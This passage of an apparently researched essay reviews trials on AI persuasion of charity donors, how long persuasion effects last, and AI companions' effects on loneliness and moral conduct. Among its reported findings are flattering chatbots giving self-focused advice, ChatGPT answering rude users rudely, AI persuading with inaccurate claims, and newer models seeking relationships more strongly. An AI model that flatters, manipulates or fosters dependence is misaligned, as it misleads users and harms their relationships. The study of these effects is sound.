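This is a large effect on behaviour, and stronger evidence than the donation experiments with VR, which were mostly disappointing. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. However, the stakes were low, and people who give 21 pence more from an unexpected bonus might not give more from their wages.

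Caffier and colleagues tested written appeals instead of conversations. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, participants read six social media posts for cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. They could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The AI's posts attracted slightly more money. Because everyone read both kinds of post, the experiments don't show whether AI made people more generous overall.

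### After the conversation ends

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the British team gave participants from the Save the Children trial a new £1 bonus and again let them choose how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (95% interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more), so most of the AI's original 14.7-pence lead had gone. The control group originally had only 341 people, so it is hard to rule out a small lasting effect of either kind of conversation.

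Opinions lasted slightly better. In the other three experiments, the AI and various human persuaders, including champion debaters, had argued for positions on British policy. Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 of those participants again after five to ten months:

| Persuader | Shift in agreement on the day (0 to 100) | Shift months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
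| People | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

After ten months, the AI's effect on policy opinions was still detectable but had shrunk by about 85%. This is a better guide to durability than the Hong Kong experiment because regression to the mean can't explain the result. The side the AI argued for did not depend on the participant's first answer, and the researchers compared participants with a control group at the follow-up. They had not preregistered the follow-up, but they used the same analyses as before. Changes in moral judgement might last longer than changes in policy opinion, but a real effect in Hong Kong could also have lasted the two weeks measured and faded later.

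The policy experiments also suggest why AI persuasion works equally well for good and bad ends. The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to keep its messages as short as theirs and write them as slowly. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Costello's group, which had used AI to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, has since shown that AI can also persuade people to believe them.

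Participants in the Save the Children trial had only one conversation, of about ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to such effects.

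## Weeks with an AI companion

Donors in the Save the Children trial talked with the chatbot for about ten minutes, and its effect on giving was undetectable months later. People may talk with an AI companion every evening for a year. Supporters think this repetition could improve how users treat others, because people pick up habits from those they spend time with. In at least six randomised trials, people talked regularly with a chatbot for two to five weeks. These trials mostly measured loneliness, wellbeing and attachment to the chatbot, and none tested whether users became more helpful, more honest or less aggressive towards other people.

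### Patience, reflection, practice and fairness

Kevin Kelly suggests that patient, kind AI friends could improve our behaviour. This depends on people imitating them, and there is some evidence that users do imitate chatbots. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) describe research in which users of Replika, a companion app, came to write more like their chatbot over time. They also suggest that children could learn politeness and patience from voice assistants. In interviews about companions with a virtual body, reported in *If I Can See You* (2026), one user thought such a companion could make people "more patient or understanding when interacting with humans".

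But a chatbot can be patient without effort, and its user rarely needs to be patient in return. A father who is late and tired has to stay calm when his four-year-old refuses for the third time to put on her shoes. An evening with an uncomplaining AI companion shows him calm behaviour but gives him no practice at it, and he may simply come to expect more patience from everyone else.

AI does not always set a good example either. Researchers at Lancaster University tested how ChatGPT responds when people are rude to it over several turns. The university's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* reports that ChatGPT was sometimes ruder than people. Euronews (2026) quotes part of its reply to a threat of violence in a parking dispute: "Threatening people over parking, real tough guy aren't you?" Overall, ChatGPT was less impolite than people. OpenAI told Euronews that the model in the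 study, GPT-4o, is no longer available.

A companion might also help its user think before a quarrel, which is roughly what Mustafa Suleyman says Copilot does. For example, someone furious with her sister can describe the argument to a chatbot instead of sending the message she has typed. Whether this helps depends on the chatbot's reply. People who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot were less willing to make peace than those who used a critical one. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a flattering chatbot gave less prosocial and more self-focused advice than neutral or challenging versions.

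In another of their experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral AI. Those with the flattering AI felt less need to talk the problem through with a friend, partner or relative (d = 0.26), and expected that person to need more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). These are small differences in what people expected, but they suggest that flattery could make people less likely to talk to a friend who might see the other side of a quarrel.

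The argument for practising with a chatbot is that a shy or awkward person can rehearse without risking embarrassment. According to a survey cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 18% of teenagers use AI companions to practise social interactions. The trials of coached practice with simulated patients suggest that rehearsal can improve what people say, at least when they get feedback.

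The psychologist Paul Bloom has defended AI companions as a comfort for lonely people, but in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) he says that people benefit from friction with others who disagree with them and don't want to hear every story. A teenager may gain the confidence to start a conversation by practising with a chatbot, but the practice lacks this friction because the chatbot will never need help moving house or sulk over a forgotten birthday. If the teenager then spends less time with people, the practice could leave them worse at dealing with difficult ones.

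Bloom also argues that chatbots may be fairer than people because they lack the bias of human empathy. An AI therapist, for example, is less likely than a human one to be prejudiced against a client with an accent. That would help the client, but it would not make the client fairer to others. A companion also usually gets only its user's side of a story, which is a poor basis for an impartial opinion.

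Another objection is that users may come to depend on the companion. One person interviewed for *If I Can See You* said that dating someone, whether a real person or another AI, would damage the relationship with an embodied companion. A user who feels this way might be kind to other people but spend less time with them.

### Artificial moral advisers

The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose an AI system designed to improve moral decisions. They base it on Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and has no personal stake in the outcome. The adviser would be as disinterested, dispassionate and consistent as Firth's observer, but it would take account of the user's own principles and values instead of applying one absolute standard.

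Suppose a manager believes that jobs should go to the best candidate but wants to hire her nephew. An AI adviser could point out the conflict, and she could then abandon the plan or reconsider the principle. Philosophers call it reflective equilibrium when a person's principles fit their judgements about particular cases. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that an adviser would help people reach this equilibrium and would strengthen their autonomy. It is less clear how much it could help someone whose values are themselves the problem.

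Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose a Socratic assistant that would question the manager about her reasons and leave her to reach her own conclusion. The proposal partly responds to the worry that people who get moral verdicts from a machine will lose the ability to judge for themselves.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) discuss this risk of deskilling in *Rage against the authority machines*. They argue that moral advisers should inspire people to act well instead of merely telling them what to do. The die-rolling experiment supports their concern about motivation, because advice to be honest made no detectable difference to cheating among people who already knew that cheating was wrong. The manager may also already know that favouritism is unfair.

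*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes how researchers have begun to build such advisers from language models. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser has no stake in what the user decides, but a company that sells a companion needs the user to come back, and the manager may not come back to a chatbot that criticises her plan.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial comparing chatbots that tried to form a relationship, for instance by expressing emotions and interest in the user, with colder ones. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. A company that trains its models on ratings of single conversations would therefore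 overestimate how much people value this behaviour over a month. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking.

### Three weeks of Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The word games involved no AI but were a good active control, since both groups typed alone on a similar-looking website every day.

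Time-stamped screenshots showed that the 155 people who finished the study, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games, did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. They earned $110 plus bonuses, so the trial measured the effects of a companion on people who were paid to use it. People who seek one out may be lonelier, talk to it for longer and respond differently.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured with an 18-item questionnaire about friendships, family relationships and belonging. They also gave similar answers when asked whether their daily task had helped or harmed their social interactions and relationships. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.45 or more, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

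Replika users differed on one measure, reporting a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and two weeks (1.94 against 1.49), but not after three. This may not be a benefit, because people were answering questions about whether they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to right now, and a person whose needs were unmet would also say yes. Chance may also have contributed, since the two results come from 15 comparisons (five measures at three dates).

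Guingrich and Graziano instead emphasise that participants who saw Replika as more human-like, for example by attributing feelings or consciousness to it, reported that it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52). Participants mostly described these effects as positive. The researchers propose that people who want social contact tend to see a chatbot as human-like, and that this makes their conversations with it carry over into their relationships with people.

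The evidence for that explanation is weak, because participants were not randomly assigned to see Replika as human-like. People who tend to see a mind in software may also be more likely to say that it helped them. Results from the word-game group support this suspicion. Players who attributed more human qualities to the games also said that the games had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.33), although Wordle is unlikely to have changed how they got on with their families. People who saw Replika as more human-like did not score differently on the social health questionnaire either.

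The study found little evidence that people became dependent on Replika. Four weeks after it ended, 22% of follow-up survey respondents in the Replika group said they had kept using the app, compared with 62% in the word-game group who had kept playing.

### Larger trials and longer surveys

The best-known larger trial had no comparison group that went without AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The outcomes, all self-reported, were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

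By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to talk, so it could be that people used ChatGPT more because they had nobody else to talk to.

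The trial also gives some evidence on whether a chatbot can improve social behaviour by encouraging it. In text conversations, ChatGPT reminded users of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages and suggested social activities in about 15%. The voice versions did both less often, but the text group did not report socialising more than the voice groups.

In Kirk and colleagues' larger and more precise trial, 2,028 British adults chatted with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions made people feel sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

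The same versions made almost no difference to social health, a measure that combined loneliness with contact with friends and family. The estimated benefit was 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). This rules out all but a tiny advantage for a friendlier chatbot over a colder one, but it doesn't show how either compares with having no chatbot. The researchers recorded one behavioural outcome, but it concerned how participants treated the AI rather than other people. About 44% took the time to say goodbye to it at the end.

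Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial had 1,364 American participants. One group had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Users of the flattering version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. The paper's main text compares satisfaction only between the AI groups, so the difference may have arisen because the neutral version raised satisfaction, not because the flattering one lowered it.

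This trial came closest to examining moral conduct. Many of the dilemmas concerned questionable behaviour towards other people, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Users of the flattering AI got more self-focused advice and reported stronger intentions to follow it. The researchers also asked participants what they had done because of the advice, but did not ask the friends or relatives involved. Users of the flattering and neutral versions did not differ in intellectual humility, which includes willingness to admit that one may be wrong.

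Some results favour companions. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks, encouraging 89 of them to discuss feelings and relationships with a chatbot every day while the other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. Guingrich and Graziano report that the chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot but not dependent on it. The users also increasingly said they liked spending time with other people, though this doesn't show that they treated others better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which chatbot users felt less lonely and more connected to their university than a group that received nothing. Because the comparison group had no alternative activity, the study can't show whether the chatbot was necessary.

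Longer studies have not used random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a survey of 2,000 adults, repeated four times over a year, that linked even small increases in chatbot use to loneliness. Difficult events in users' lives could partly explain both results. For example, someone who goes through a divorce may lose friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

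### A chatbot or a fellow student

Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, reports a preregistered trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, some texted another new student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

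Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot Sam improved students' mood after a conversation but reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which may have given them an advantage. A third of the students who texted a person exchanged contact details at the end.

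The messages are more relevant to moral conduct than the loneliness scores. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students paired with Sam expressed far less empathy than students paired with each other. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that Sam may have failed to ease loneliness because its users received support but had no opportunity to offer any. Two weeks with Sam gave students less practice at kindness than two weeks with another student, which matters if kindness improves with practice.

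This is also the only one of the six trials in which researchers examined how participants spoke to another person. It can't show whether Sam changed how students did this, because those who texted Sam had no human partner. Pairing everyone with a new student for a few days afterwards would have shown whether Sam's users wrote to that person more kindly or less kindly than the journal writers did.

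### No measure of moral conduct

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Main outcomes | Treatment of other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Loneliness, social health, desire to connect, perceived effect on relationships | Not recorded |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | Usual use of AI and the internet | Attachment, dependence, perceived empathy, liking for company | Not recorded |
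| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | Not recorded |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | Liking, attachment, wellbeing, social health, saying goodbye to the AI | Not recorded |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Other AI styles, or no AI | Preference for AI advice, feeling understood, humility, social satisfaction, time with others | Self-reported actions after advice |
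| Li | 2 weeks | A fellow student, or a journal | Loneliness, mood, empathy in messages | Only in the group that texted a person |

No trial published up to late 2026 appears to have measured helping, honesty or aggression towards people after weeks of using an AI companion. The trials therefore can neither support nor refute the claim that companions improve moral conduct. Changes in loneliness or mood don't show whether conduct improved, because a person can become less lonely and stay just as selfish, or feel worse during a month of visiting his sick mother every day. A trial that finds no harm to relationships also has not shown that they improved.

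Researchers could end a three-week trial with an existing measure such as the dictator game or the private die roll, both of which involve real money. Better still, they could recruit pairs of flatmates and give one of each pair an AI companion. The other, who wouldn't know which app the first was using, would keep a daily record of favours, apologies and rows. Several months of these records would be better evidence of moral improvement than loneliness questionnaires.

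Fang, Kirk and Ibrahim's teams all used models that are now well behind the best available. A newer companion might give wiser advice or remember more about the people in its user's life, but it might also be harder to stop using.

### From chatbots to people

The robot ethicist Kate Darling says nobody knows whether the way someone treats a chatbot carries over to other people, though people often assume it does. In *Robots are already with us*, an article for BBC Science Focus, she recalls a man who asked her whether a colleague's repeated abuse of the company's chatbot was a matter for human resources. Parents also worried that voice assistants would make their children rude, and Amazon and Google responded with optional features that encourage children to say please and thank you.

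Guingrich and Graziano (2024) propose a theory of how people's treatment of chatbots could affect their treatment of other people. When a chatbot seems conscious, they argue, the user relies on the same mental habits as when dealing with a person. Using those habits, whether kind or cruel, strengthens them, and the user then applies them to people. On this account, how users treat a chatbot matters even if the chatbot feels nothing.

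Some of their evidence comes from a study that followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers reported that children gave the assistants loud, aggressive commands and often used the same tone with friends and family. One parent said their son shouted when ignored because Google responded to shouting. A child could plausibly learn a bad habit this way, but small children also shout in homes without a voice assistant, and the study as described had no such homes for comparison.

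*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner to write a funny caption for a photograph. The partner was always GPT-4, but some participants believed it was a person called Alex, while others knew it was an AI. Participants then rated a caption supposedly written by another person, Taylor.

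Participants who had worked with an AI rated Taylor lower in both experiments (d = 0.24 in the first). In the second, the difference remained when participants expected Taylor to see the rating, so those who had worked with an AI were apparently willing to let Taylor know of their harsher judgement. They had also been more demanding towards the AI than the other group had been towards "Alex", though no less polite.

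These experiments are the best evidence that talking to an AI can affect how people treat each other, but they leave the cause uncertain. Every group had a partner before rating Taylor's caption, so working with an AI may have made people harsher, or a few friendly minutes with "Alex" may have made them more generous. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to be demanding, so a demanding manner may not have caused the low ratings. The effect was small, and it concerned ratings of a joke caption. The researchers measured it immediately and say that future work needs to find out how long it lasts.

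The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that carry-over depends on seeing the AI as human-like, since the harsher ratings came from people who knew they had worked with a machine. There is also some evidence that human-like machines can make people less considerate. Guingrich and Graziano's 2025 paper cites an experiment by Kim and McGill in which people watched a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers. If companions have a similar effect, more lifelike designs could increase users' affection for the chatbot but make them less considerate towards people.
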